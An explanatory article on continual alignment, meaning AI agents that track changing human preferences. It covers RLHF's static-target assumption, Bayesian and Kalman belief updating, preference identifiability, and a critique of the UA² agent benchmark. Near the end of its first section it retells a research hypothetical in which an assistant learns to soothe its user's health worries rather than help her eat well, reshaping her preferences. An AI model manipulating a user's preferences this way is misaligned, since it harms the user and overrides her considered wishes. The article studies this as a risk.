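# Continual alignment: keeping AI agents aligned with human preferences that change

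## What continual alignment means

Continual alignment is the proposal that an AI agent should keep adapting to people's preferences as they change, instead of serving one target that its developers fixed during training. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human preferences and values.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant now has clear but conflicting instructions from the same person, who gave the earlier ones because she expected to make requests like the later one.

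Alice's assistant is an agent, meaning software that acts for someone. It chooses restaurants and places orders, while a plain chatbot would only answer questions. A preference is a person's ranking of some outcomes or actions above others. At first Alice ranks a dinner that protects her health above one she would enjoy more, but when she asks for fast food she seems to reverse that ranking. Her intention is narrower than a preference because it is what she wants from the agent in a given task. She may state only part of it in her request, as when she says "Order me dinner" without mentioning the price, the time or her peanut allergy.

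To let a machine work with preferences, researchers usually turn them into numbers. A reward function is a rule giving each step of an agent's behaviour a number that stands for how much someone prefers it. In the usual notation, R(s, a, s′) is the reward when the agent takes action a in situation s and situation s′ follows. A reward function for the Alice of January might give +5 to a delivered salad, 0 to a polite refusal and −10 to a delivered burger. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. "Refuse every order for fast food" is a policy, and so is "order whatever Alice last asked for". Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps H:

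$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The situations and actions in this formula carry a time index t, but R does not, so the same rule scores the burger in January and in June. R is therefore a static target, meaning a preference or reward function that the designer treats as the same at all times. Carroll and colleagues point out that existing alignment techniques make this assumption in practice, then build a formal model in which reward functions can change.

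The assumption also sits inside the standard method for training chat assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. From many such comparisons they train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. Then they adjust the language model itself so that its responses score well, with a constraint that keeps the updates stable. The commonest link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

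$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead for A predicts that people will pick A about 88% of the time. The formula doesn't account for when a comparison was made, so one from three years ago and one from last week count equally as evidence for a single scoring rule. If people changed their minds in between, the reward model learns a compromise that may not fit their preferences in either period.

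*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) treats alignment as Bayesian inference. The prior is a language model that has learned only to imitate text, and training conditions it on evidence about human preferences. More evidence normally improves the estimate of those preferences if they stay the same, but if they have changed, more of the old evidence makes the estimate more confident without making it more correct.

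### Two uses of the term

In its first sense, continual alignment means that an agent keeps inferring what its user now wants while it works for them. *Towards Unified Alignment Between Agents, Humans, and Environment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase in roughly this sense, for agents that evolve through lifelong interaction. The underlying language model doesn't have to change, because the agent can keep its updated estimate of the user's preferences in the conversation or in a file of notes.

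In the second use, continual alignment means that developers repeatedly train a model on new preference data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Models* that this differs from repeated training on new text or new tasks because the target itself changes over time. Ordinary RLHF trains a model once on a fixed set of preferences, so developers have to repeat the whole procedure when a regulation changes, a cultural norm shifts, or someone discovers a new way for the model to fail. Continual alignment aims to satisfy current preferences while preserving the earlier behaviour that people had checked and approved. *LifeAlign* (2025), which presents a training method with the same aim, uses the term "lifelong alignment".

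For Alice, the first kind would mean that her assistant notices on a Tuesday evening that her orders have changed and works out how to respond. The second would mean that its maker hears from thousands of customers who find the refusals overbearing, and in the autumn releases a version that refuses less. Either can succeed where the other fails. A freshly retrained model may keep following what its user said ten messages ago, even though the user has since changed their mind, and an agent that follows its user closely may run on a model whose general standards for rudeness or harm are two years out of date.

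Both uses belong to what some writers call dynamic alignment, as opposed to static alignment. The two interpret "what people want" differently, in a way philosophers describe with the terms *de re* and *de dicto*. Someone with a standing order for "the soup of the day" may mean lentil, because that was the soup when she placed the order (*de re*), or whatever soup is on the board each day (*de dicto*). Similarly, a statically aligned system keeps following what people wanted at training time, while a dynamically aligned system follows what they want now. Repeated retraining falls somewhere between the two, since each released model has a fixed target but the target can change from one model to the next.

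Static alignment has advantages. Developers can examine a fixed target before release, and an intruder cannot corrupt the agent just by posing as a user with new wishes. A static agent also has less reason to monitor people. A dynamic agent must keep gathering evidence of what its user wants, from conversations, purchases or perhaps location, which reduces privacy. It must also choose between conflicting wants, such as a resolution made in the morning and a craving that night. But a static target holds people to what they, or their predecessors, wanted when training stopped, regardless of what they have learned since.

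Alice's example does not fall entirely on the dynamic side, though, because her first instruction asked for a static target where food was concerned. A dynamic agent that took that instruction seriously might conclude that Alice wants an assistant that won't give in about food.

### Five histories behind one request

The assistant never observes a preference directly. It sees a message asking for fast food from someone who used to forbid it, and at least five different histories could end in that message:

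- A changed preference: Alice knows the risks as well as she did in January, and now cares more about enjoying her dinner.
- A changed belief about the facts: her doctor has told her that the worrying blood test belonged to another patient.
- A detail disclosed late: she always meant the ban to end with her treatment, which finished on Friday, and only now mentions it.
- A preference that always depended on context: she has never minded fast food on long drives, and tonight she is at a motorway service station.
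- A random slip: she tapped the wrong suggested reply.

The first two are the hardest to tell apart, because Alice's ranking of dinners actually changes in both. In the second, however, her ranking of health against pleasure doesn't change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences calls the first kind valuational change and the second doxastic change (*doxastic* means "to do with belief"). In its example of doxastic change, someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes fluoride prevents cavities may well drop that preference if she stops believing it, although she dislikes cavities as much as before.

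A model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey makes the difference exact. Before the doctor calls, Alice already has conditional preferences, among them a ranking of dinners on the supposition A that her blood test is fine. Once she accepts A, that conditional ranking becomes her actual one:

$$\succcurlyeq_{t+1} \; = \; \succcurlyeq_A$$

Here ≽ means "ranks at least as high as". Alice's valuation of each complete way the world might be is the same before and after. To tell whether a belief or a valuation changed, we can ask whether the Alice of January would have placed the same order after hearing the doctor's news. If so, a belief changed. If she would still have refused the burger, some of her valuations changed. The test is hard to run because we can't go back and ask her, but the answer affects what the assistant should do. If Alice's new belief came from a hoax website, a helpful assistant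 would correct her before taking the order.

Some authors doubt that the first history ever occurs, and hold that underlying preferences stay stable even when surface preferences change. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that self-restraint makes little sense without real preference change, because people who restrain themselves are planning around a future self whose motives will differ. Alice's first instruction is such a plan.

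The late detail is different because nothing about Alice has changed except what she has said. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes this distinction in its formal description of a user, which records the task, its details, and which of those details the user has revealed so far. A user who asks for a good restaurant in New York and then adds "I am vegan" has revealed another detail without changing the intention. Replacing New York with Brooklyn revises the intention, and moving on from finding a restaurant to booking one switches the task. The distinction also affects whether the assistant's earlier refusals were right. If Alice changed her mind today, the assistant was right to refuse her yesterday. But if she had always meant the ban to end on Friday, refusing her on Saturday was a mistake, even though the assistant could not have known.

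A context-dependent preference should be represented as one rule with a condition, not as two rules where the second replaces the first. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who does not want breakfast right after eating breakfast. It would be odd to say that this person's taste in food had changed. But if the date counts as context, any change in preference can be redescribed as a constant preference for "salads before March, burgers after". The category is therefore useful only if context is limited to conditions that can recur, such as hunger, company or a long drive.

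Temptation fits none of the five well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models it with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away keeps only a fraction of its value, such as 1/(1 + d). Under that rule, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. If both rewards are delayed by thirty days, the preference reverses, because the $100 is then worth about $3.23 and the $110 about $3.44. Someone following this rule would therefore plan to wait for the $110 but take the $100 when the day came. Alice may have had such a rule all along. Whether to say that her preference changed, or that it stayed constant but depends on how near the reward is, is partly a question of terminology, and neither description settles which of her instructions the assistant should follow.

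An observer often cannot tell such histories apart from behaviour alone. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated diner takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, comes near a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Depending on their assumptions, an observer could explain this by a liking for donuts, a false belief about one of the shops, a temptation the diner failed to foresee, or random noise. Evans and colleagues conclude that a few observed actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. The people they asked to explain such walks also gave several different explanations.

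Current methods for learning reward functions do little to separate these causes. They absorb moods, biases and mistaken beliefs along with preferences, so the reward function they recover can shift in any of the five cases. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief or a full stomach should not generally count as a change of reward, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate these factors. An assistant that cannot tell a slip from a change of heart may keep sending Alice burgers she does not want, or keep overruling her after her preferences have changed.

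### Drift in the person and drift in the agent

The assistant can also change while Alice's preferences stay the same. Suppose Alice still wants her ban, but an update meant to speed up ordering has made the assistant worse at refusing, so the burger still arrives. Here the agent's own goals or learned behaviour have changed, and the developer should restore the old behaviour, whereas a real change in Alice's preferences would be a reason to replace it.

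The two problems are easy to confuse because their vocabulary overlaps. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "continual alignment under drift" to mean protection against the second problem, in which online tool use, further preference training or a move to new settings gradually overwrites behaviour that was initially aligned. In this report, preference drift means change in a person's or a population's preferences, and forgetting means a model's loss of earlier learned behaviour when it trains on something new.

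The problems are separate but they interact. Each update to match people's new preferences can make the agent forget old ones that still hold. Unwanted changes are also harder to notice in an agent whose behaviour is supposed to change, because an observer has to work out whether the person's preferences changed first. Chen and colleagues also distinguish forgetting, where behaviour that used to comply gets worse, from conflict, where two norms that are both in force cannot both be met. They find that most current training methods address only forgetting. Alice's two instructions may well conflict, in which case an assistant that remembered both perfectly would still have to choose between them.

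A proposal for continual alignment therefore has to answer four questions. The first is what the target is now: Alice's latest words, the preference behind them, or something she would endorse on reflection. The second is how the agent learns it, given that many different histories produce the same message. The third is whose preferences count, or which moment's, when the Alice of January and the Alice of June disagree. The fourth is whether the agent may change the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues continue their story with an assistant trained to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, which would have horrified her at the start.

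## The proposal to align agents with people, surroundings and costs together

The phrase "continual alignment", as applied to agents built on language models, goes back to a paper that Yang and colleagues posted in February 2024. The paper is mostly about a set of principles called Unified Alignment for Agents, or UA². Yang and colleagues argue that an agent should simultaneously fit all three parts of the system it works in: the people it helps, the environment it acts in, and the agent itself. The International Conference on Machine Learning published a version that July as *Position* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), using its label for papers that argue for a direction of research.

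The agent has three targets, one from each part of the system. *Human intentions* are what the people want, including whatever a request leaves unsaid, which the agent has to find out over several turns by asking or by learning from the results of its actions. *Environmental dynamics* are the rules by which the surroundings respond to the agent's actions. *Self-constraints* are limits on the time and money the agent uses, including the fees for calls to a commercial language model. Alice's assistant would meet all three targets if it worked out that "Order me dinner" means a meal without peanuts, knew that the kitchen closes at ten, and didn't spend six dollars on computing to order a nine-dollar meal.

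Yang and colleagues want researchers to treat the targets together because progress on one can set back another. An agent that attempts the same purchase thirty times learns a lot about the website, but the attempts cost more than most shoppers would accept.

### Change in the environment but not in the person

The mathematics in the proposal describes the environment:

$$\mathbf{s}_{n+1} \sim \pi(\mathbf{s}_n, \mathbf{a}_n)$$

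Here sₙ is the state of the environment at step n, aₙ is the agent's action, and the sign ~ means that chance may play a part in which state comes next. The letter π stands for the environment's rule in this formula, and not for the agent's policy. Yang and colleagues list three things that make the rule hard to learn:

- Partial observability: the agent sees only a series of observations, o₁ to oₙ, and has to reconstruct the true state sₙ from them. A restaurant's website doesn't show how far behind the kitchen is.
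- Temporality: the rule itself depends on the time t, so the same order can have a different result after the menu changes at five.
- Stochasticity: random events that have almost nothing to do with the agent's action interfere with the result, as when the courier gets a puncture.

With time added, the formula becomes

$$\mathbf{s}_{n+1} \sim \pi(\mathbf{s}_n, \mathbf{a}_n, t)$$

All three difficulties concern the environment. Yang and colleagues accept that people's instructions may not reveal their preferences, but they do not express those preferences in a formula or index them by time. They describe environments as changing and say budgets may differ between tasks, but they describe human intentions only as diverse and ambiguous.

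One could fix this by treating the user as part of the environment, so that sₙ includes what Alice wants and t covers her changes of mind. But the formula also contains aₙ, so the agent's own actions could then alter what Alice wants. The paper doesn't discuss that possibility. Inferring a preference that is both hidden and changing also requires a model of the person, which UA² doesn't provide.

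Yang and colleagues discuss continual alignment in one paragraph near the end of their paper, among suggestions for future research. They hope for self-evolving agents that become more efficient and better at solving problems in general, but they don't say how such an agent would update itself or how anyone would check that it still did what its user wanted. They write about agents that improve and don't mention people who change, so their paper is a source for the phrase more than for the idea. *Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (2024), which appeared a month earlier, came closer to the idea with an evolutionary method for keeping agents aligned with changing norms.

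### What existing tests left out

Yang and colleagues reviewed 19 benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing agents, to see how far research was from the three targets. In 17 of them, the instructions stated the goal outright, so the agent did not have to discover the user's intention. They labelled the other two "fixed and given". One of these is WebArena, a set of tasks on websites in which the user's intention stays the same from task to task but is given in the instructions.

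The benchmarks covered the environment better, though unevenly. Sixteen hid part of the environment's state from the agent, but only three had surroundings that changed over time and only four included random events. Six counted the agent's actions as a cost, and the review lists none that counted money.

No benchmark in the review had an intention that changed. Yang and colleagues then built a test in which the intention is hidden rather than given, but it still doesn't change.

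### The altered shop

They started from WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products. An agent reads an instruction, searches, clicks and buys. Its reward depends on how well the purchase matches the instruction, and the purchase counts as a success only if it earns the full reward.

The experimenters invented ten users and gave each a sequence of 50 instructions for the agent. Each user has a basic preference, which the experimenters wrote as a sentence and tied to a product attribute that the sentence doesn't name. One user's sentence is "I cannot care enough for the cute creatures in this world", and the attribute is *cruelty-free*. The sentence appears in all 50 of that user's instructions, so the preference is hidden only in the sense that the agent has to infer the attribute from it.

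In 298 of the 500 tasks, the purchase has to satisfy both the instruction and the user's basic preference, as when the animal lover wants toner for sensitive skin. In another 97, the basic preference is irrelevant, as when the user wants a nightstand that is easy to install. In the remaining 105, the agent also has to infer an extra preference from the user's history. For example, the animal lover asks for eco-friendly face towels that fit past purchases, and most of the recent requests were for sensitive-skin products, so the towels should be eco-friendly, cruelty-free and suitable for sensitive skin.

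The shop's search results also depend on what the agent has clicked before. One algorithm moves up products that shoppers with similar tastes ranked highly, and a second, with a quarter of the weight, reorders them according to the agent's own past actions. ChatGPT played the 30 other shoppers whose rankings the first algorithm needs. The agent therefore can't see part of the environment's state. However, the shop changes only in response to clicks, and Yang and colleagues left random events for later work. The test mainly covers partial observability, one of the three difficulties in their formulas.

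A counter adds up the model fees and an estimated delay for each action on the website. A search adds about 0.6 seconds and thinking adds no delay, on the grounds that the fees already reflect how much the model is used.

Their own agent adds a memory to ReAct, a common method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in text and acting. After a task, the agent stores the actions that helped it towards a high reward, along with the instruction, in a separate memory for each user. Given a new instruction, it finds the stored instruction with the most similar wording and uses the actions saved with that instruction as a first plan.

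This design would struggle with a user whose preferences changed. The retrieval rule compares wording and ignores dates, so the agent could use a purchase from before the change as its plan just as easily as one from after it. The agent also has to identify which purchases earned a high reward, and it can do so only because the shop scores them against preferences that the experimenters wrote down. This is relevant to the objection that such proposals assume preferences are known beforehand.

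### Results

The comparison included plain ReAct and a version that samples three answers and takes a vote. It also included Reflexion, in which the agent critiques its attempt and tries again, and LATS, which searches through many possible sequences of actions. All of them ran on versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents. Rewards range from 0 to 100, and lower gaps are supposed to be better.

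| Agent | Reward | Success rate | Intention gap | Environment gap | Time per task | Fees per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.3 | 8.0% | 11.7% | 14.9% | 1.7 s | $0.013 |
| ReAct with voting | 49.9 | 7.4% | 14.4% | 14.6% | 1.7 s | $0.039 |
| Reflexion | 44.4 | 13.8% | 22.5% | 25.7% | 5.5 s | $0.045 |
| LATS | 52.4 | 10.0% | 18.5% | 14.3% | 125.9 s | $5.508 |
| ReAct with memory (the new agent) | 51.9 | 9.6% | 6.7% | 14.8% | 1.8 s | $0.014 |

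In Yang and colleagues' own figures, LATS has the highest reward and Reflexion the highest success rate, while their new agent comes second on reward and third on success. They report that LATS and Reflexion lead on these measures, but a little later they write that their agent achieves the top performance in both.

LATS is hard to compare with the other methods. It cost so much that the researchers ran it on only one user, with a different version of GPT-3.5, and its 10% success rate amounts to five purchases out of 50. The reported time and money ratios also don't match the table. The researchers say LATS took more than 100 times the time and nearly 200 times the money of other methods, but the table's figures give ratios of about 73 and 424 against ReAct. Even so, $5.51 in fees for one purchase is a good reason to include cost among the targets.

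Plain ReAct is the most useful comparison, since the new agent is ReAct with a memory added. The memory raised the number of successful purchases from 40 to 48 out of 500, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it barely changed the environment gap. Any support the experiment gives the new design therefore has to come from the intention gap.

### The alignment gap and its sign

To measure the intention gap, Yang and colleagues ran each agent a second time in a reduced version of the shop, where the users' basic and inferred preferences didn't count towards the reward. They define the gap as

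$$G_{\mathrm{HI}} = \frac{R_{\mathrm{full}} - R_{\mathrm{HI}}}{R_{\mathrm{full}}} \times 100\%$$

where R_full is the reward in the complete test and R_HI is the reward in the reduced one. They expect agents to do better in the reduced test because it asks less of them. But in that case R_HI is larger than R_full and the gap should be negative, whereas every gap in the table above is positive. For the new agent, the printed formula implies that its reward fell from 51.9 to 48.4 when the hidden preferences stopped counting. With the two terms in the numerator swapped, it rose to 55.4.

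The sign affects which agent did best. If rewards fell in the reduced test, the agents were meeting the hidden preferences more reliably than the rest of their instructions, and the agent with the smallest gap gained the least from those preferences. A mistake in writing out the formula is much more likely, because swapping the terms fits both what Yang and colleagues expected and their statement that lower is better. They can't just have dropped the minus signs, since their supplementary results include a gap of −61.9%. But they don't give the rewards from the reduced test, which would show whether they fell, and their appendices are inconsistent about whether that test left the hidden attributes out of the reward.

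Assuming there is a mistake in the paper, ReAct's reward would be about 56.2 without the hidden preferences, so they lower it by 5.9 points. They lower the new agent's reward by 3.5 points. The memory therefore seems to help with hidden preferences, although the new agent's drop is smaller partly because it scored slightly lower than ReAct on the easier test.

An agent can also have a small intention gap and still serve the user badly. One simpler prompting method had a gap of 6.1%, smaller than the new agent's, but earned a reward of only 9.8. Yang and colleagues reasonably caution that chance dominates the gaps at such low scores, so the gap is informative only alongside the reward. Their comparison also left out the methods they had classed as good at human intentions, including systems that question the user over several rounds, because involving people in the test would have taken too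 much work. The new agent's lead on intentions is therefore only over agents that were not designed for that purpose.

The main limitation for continual alignment is that the experimenters kept each user's underlying preference the same for all 50 instructions. An agent that learned at the start that its user loved animals would never have had a reason to reconsider. The 105 tasks with an extra preference come closest to testing whether an agent can track a user over time, but the experimenters ordered the instructions so that the right attribute appeared clearly more often than competing attributes in the recent history. The experiment therefore measures how well an agent discovers a hidden preference. To measure adaptation, the experimenters could have had the animal lover stop caring about cruelty-free products at instruction 25, then counted how many more purchases it took the agent to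 notice.

### Later work on the same problems

Later research has mostly taken up the parts of the proposal separately. *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation* (2025) concentrates on the fit between agent and environment. Goyal, Chang and Terry (2024) provide some evidence from users about costs and intentions in *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment*. They asked ten people to imagine an agent selling a used camera for them and showed them transcripts of negotiations that had gone badly. Two raised the agent's use of resources, and one of these wanted it to give up on buyers who opened at half the asking price. All ten found it hard to anticipate the situations the agent might face. This difficulty is a reason for an agent to keep learning what its user wants even if the user never changes, because some preferences come up only once the work has started.

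The three-part system leaves out other agents, which are central to *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025). In its example, agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company work together to deliver medical aid after an earthquake. They share that goal, but the charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government puts its own citizens first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Carichon and colleagues argue that people negotiate and reshape their preferences through such interactions, so an agent can't treat those preferences as fixed. Theirs is a position paper, and they call for simulations to test the argument.

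*SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) is closer to what Yang and colleagues hope for in their closing pages, because it treats alignment as an interaction that continues after an agent's release. It distinguishes adaptation, in which agents adjust to users over repeated use, from recalibration, in which people adjust their trust, expectations and behaviour in response to agents. UA² covers only adjustment by the agent.

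In August 2025, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* found that existing benchmarks still did not support live, multi-turn dialogue in which a user's preferences change and the agent's actions inform the conversation.

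## Inferring a preference that is hidden, changing and noisily expressed

Yang and colleagues used partial observability, temporality and stochasticity to describe an agent's surroundings, but all three also apply to the person it works for. Alice's assistant can't see her preferences, they may change between January and June, and on some evenings she may order something she wouldn't usually choose because she is tired or has guests. Tack and colleagues also model a user's intention in a conversation as hidden and changing.

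The usual mathematical tool for such problems is a hidden-state model. The hidden state is Alice's preference state θₜ, which is whatever in her determines how she evaluates things at time t. A transition rule, p(θₜ | θₜ₋₁), gives the probability of each current preference state given the previous one. An observation rule, p(oₜ | θₜ), gives the probability that Alice will say or choose oₜ if her preference state is θₜ. The agent can't see θₜ, so it keeps a belief bₜ, which assigns a probability to each preference state Alice might be in.

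### Predict, then correct

The agent updates this belief in two steps each time Alice says or does something. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, write both steps as one formula for assistants that remember their users:

$$b_t(\theta_t) \;\propto\; p(o_t \mid \theta_t) \int p(\theta_t \mid \theta_{t-1}) \, b_{t-1}(\theta_{t-1}) \, d\theta_{t-1}$$

The integral is the prediction, which applies the transition rule to the previous belief because Alice's preferences may have changed since the agent last heard from her. The factor in front is the correction, which raises the probability of preference states that made her latest choice likely and lowers that of the others. The sign ∝ means the agent then rescales the results to add up to 1.

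Suppose Alice can be in only two preference states, an old one that puts health first and a new one that puts pleasure first. She orders once a week. Under the new preference she orders a burger with probability 0.9, and under the old one with probability 0.1. The assistant starts out certain of the old preference, and its designer has assumed that Alice has a 5% chance of changing each week and never changes back. Before her first order, the assistant therefore predicts a 5% probability that she has changed. She orders a burger, and the correction gives

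$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} \approx 0.32$$

The next prediction raises this to about 36%, because an unchanged Alice has had another week in which to change. A second burger takes it to 83%. The same calculation with other assumed rates gives very different beliefs:

| Assumed chance of change per week | Belief after one burger | After two | After three |
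|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 89% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% | 98% |

Alice does the same thing in every row, so the results differ only because of the chance of change that the designer assumed before she ordered anything. If the assistant starts serving the new preference once a change is more likely than not, it switches after two burgers when the assumed chance is 5%, after three when it is 1%, and never when it is 0%. More evidence soon closes the gap between 1% and 5%, but an assistant that began certain of Alice's preference and ruled out change will not switch however much evidence it sees.

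The prediction step also changes the belief when there is no new evidence. If Alice orders nothing for ten weeks, the assistant that assumes a 5% weekly chance of change puts the probability that her preference has changed at 40%, and the one that assumes 1% puts it at about 10%.

Many systems don't allow for changes in the preference they infer. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who has put several books in a box and then asks a robot, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" The robot infers that she is collecting books, so it looks for a book on the sofa. The model keeps her goal fixed until the episode ends, which is reasonable for tidying a room. Over months, the same assumption rules out any change in what she wants. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) instead allows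 a user's hidden preferences to change between any two interactions, while the agent keeps a running estimate of them.

### How quickly to adjust

Some preferences change gradually. Let θₜ now be the amount Alice would ideally spend on dinner. Between orders, it changes by a random amount with variance q, the drift variance. What she actually spends differs from θₜ by random noise with variance r. Variance is the average squared deviation from the mean. In this case, the two-step update is called the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects. *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences* (2015) describes its use in recommender systems to track changing tastes.

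After each order, the agent moves its estimate by a fraction of the difference between what Alice spent and what it predicted. That fraction is the gain, K:

$$K = \frac{P}{P + r}, \qquad P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4qr}}{2}$$

P is the value at which the variance of the agent's prediction settles. Each correction reduces the variance from P to Pr/(P + r), and each new prediction adds q. At the settled value these two changes cancel, so P = Pr/(P + r) + q, and the formula for P is the positive solution of that equation.

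With q = 1 and r = 20, P is 5 and the gain is 0.2. If Alice spends $10 more than the agent predicted, the agent raises its estimate by $2. After a lasting change in her budget, it closes half the gap in about three orders. If the designer assumes q = 0.05 instead, the gain falls to just under 0.05 and closing half the gap takes about 14 orders. Only the ratio of q to r affects the gain, so overestimating how erratic people are slows the agent as much as underestimating, by the same factor, how much they change.

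If the designer assumes q = 0, the agent's gain falls gradually towards the formula's value of zero. Starting with no idea of Alice's budget, the agent gives her nth order a weight of 1/n, so its estimate is the average of what she has spent on all her orders so far. Her hundredth order moves the estimate by only 1% of the difference between the two. If her budget then changes, another hundred orders will move the estimate only halfway to the new figure. Meanwhile, the agent's calculated variance keeps shrinking, so it grows more confident in an estimate that is badly out of date.

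One remedy is to stop the weight of new observations from shrinking. The learning algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) does this with a constant step size, and can track a reward function that jumps at unknown times. However, its estimate keeps fluctuating even when the person's preferences stay the same.

Designers can sometimes estimate q from data instead of guessing it. Alice returns to her usual spending after an untypical evening but not after a real change, so a long enough record can separate drift from noise and reveal both variances. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (2011) reports that its method successfully learned the drift and noise in simulated data from only 0.5% of the preferences. *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015) also lets the drift rate vary over time. Both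 methods pool ratings from many people. An assistant with a record of only twelve of Alice's orders would have to use a drift rate estimated from other customers, which may be a poor guide to someone who has just had a worrying blood test.

### Beliefs kept as text

Most of what an assistant needs to know about its user doesn't fit on a numerical scale. Lu and colleagues consider exact calculation intractable for histories in ordinary language, and their system uses a language model to write beliefs as text instead of computing probabilities. Each belief is a line with four parts: a claim about the user, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and whether it is active, superseded or withdrawn. This keeps a request for oat milk in one delivery from becoming a standing order. *HyperTrace* (2026) stays closer to the formula. It keeps five weighted descriptions of what the user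 might currently want, rescores them after feedback, and introduces different kinds of description so that the belief doesn't converge on one too early. It ignores greetings and typos as unreliable evidence of preferences.

Text can hold details that a number would lose, but it also makes the assumptions harder to inspect. In Lu and colleagues' system, the chance that a preference changes is implicit in how readily the language model has learned to mark old claims as superseded. No designer sets it to a value such as 1% or 5%.

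### What choices leave open

The examples so far took the observation rule as given, with its probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour, and find that the two fields have arrived at much the same rule. The probability that someone chooses option a is

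$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)/\sigma}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')/\sigma}}$$

where Q(a) is the total reward the person expects from a and σ measures how random the choices look. With two options and σ = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Ordering the burger 90% of the time then corresponds to a lead of 2.2 points over the salad. It also corresponds to a lead of 4.4 points with σ = 2, so choices show how strong a preference is only in relation to the noise.

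The two fields also interpret the noise differently. Economists assume that Alice has reasons for each choice that the observer can't see, and that she chooses correctly given those reasons. Machine-learning researchers tend to treat her policy itself as random. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, but if Alice chooses a burger when she usually wouldn't, an assistant that treats the choice as a random slip might overrule it, while the economists would say the burger was the right dinner for that evening.

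Even when the noise is known, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, and allowing preferences to change makes this worse. If Alice's reward function can be different every day, any series of orders fits the explanation that she always wanted exactly what she ordered. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the possibilities with assumptions, such as that the reward function switches as few times as possible. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) relies on explicit conditions to recover changing preferences and constrains how they vary over time. Like the 1% and 5% in the burger example, these assumptions about the person don't come from the data.

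Choices also mix preferences with beliefs about the facts. In the classic theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, a person values an action x by averaging over the possible states of the world w:

$$\nu(x) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, u(x(w))$$

Here p(w) is how likely Alice thinks each state is, and u is how much she values the outcome of her action in that state. Suppose she turns down a burger because she is unsure about her blood test. She may think there is a 50% chance of bad news, and value the burger at −8 if the news is bad and +4 if it is good. That averages −2, which is worse than the 0 she gets from going without. Or she may think the chance is 20%, with values of −20 and +2.5, which also averages −2. The assistant sees the same refusal in both cases. If the true chance is 20%, telling her so in the first case would raise her average to +1.6, and she would order the burger. In the second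 case she already knows the chance is 20% and still doesn't want the burger.

Savage separated belief from taste by assuming state independence, which means that an outcome is worth the same to a person whichever state of the world is true. This assumption is doubtful when her health is uncertain, because the same dinner may be worth less to her if she is ill. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) doesn't assume state independence. Its agent learns ν directly from choices, which lets it predict what a person will choose but not separate her beliefs from her tastes. The agent can recover only how ν orders the options, because any rescaling that keeps this order predicts the same error-free choices.

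Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the most general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including all of that person's biases. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce the one from the other. So even an observer who could predict everything a person will do couldn't infer the person's reward function from behaviour alone. Suppose Alice refuses burgers at noon and orders them at midnight. She might value exactly that pattern and plan well, or value nothing and act by reflex. She might even hate midnight burgers but always choose what she likes least. Asking her doesn't settle it, because her answer is more behaviour that needs interpreting.

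Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the reflex and the perversity, because these absurd explanations are among the simplest. "She wants whatever she does" is very short, while a realistic list of human biases is long. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in the realistic account produces the same behaviour and adds almost nothing to its length. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since how simple an explanation is depends on the language used to write it. They conclude that an agent needs some assumptions, which it can't get from observation, about what counts as rational or worth wanting. People seem to share such assumptions, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

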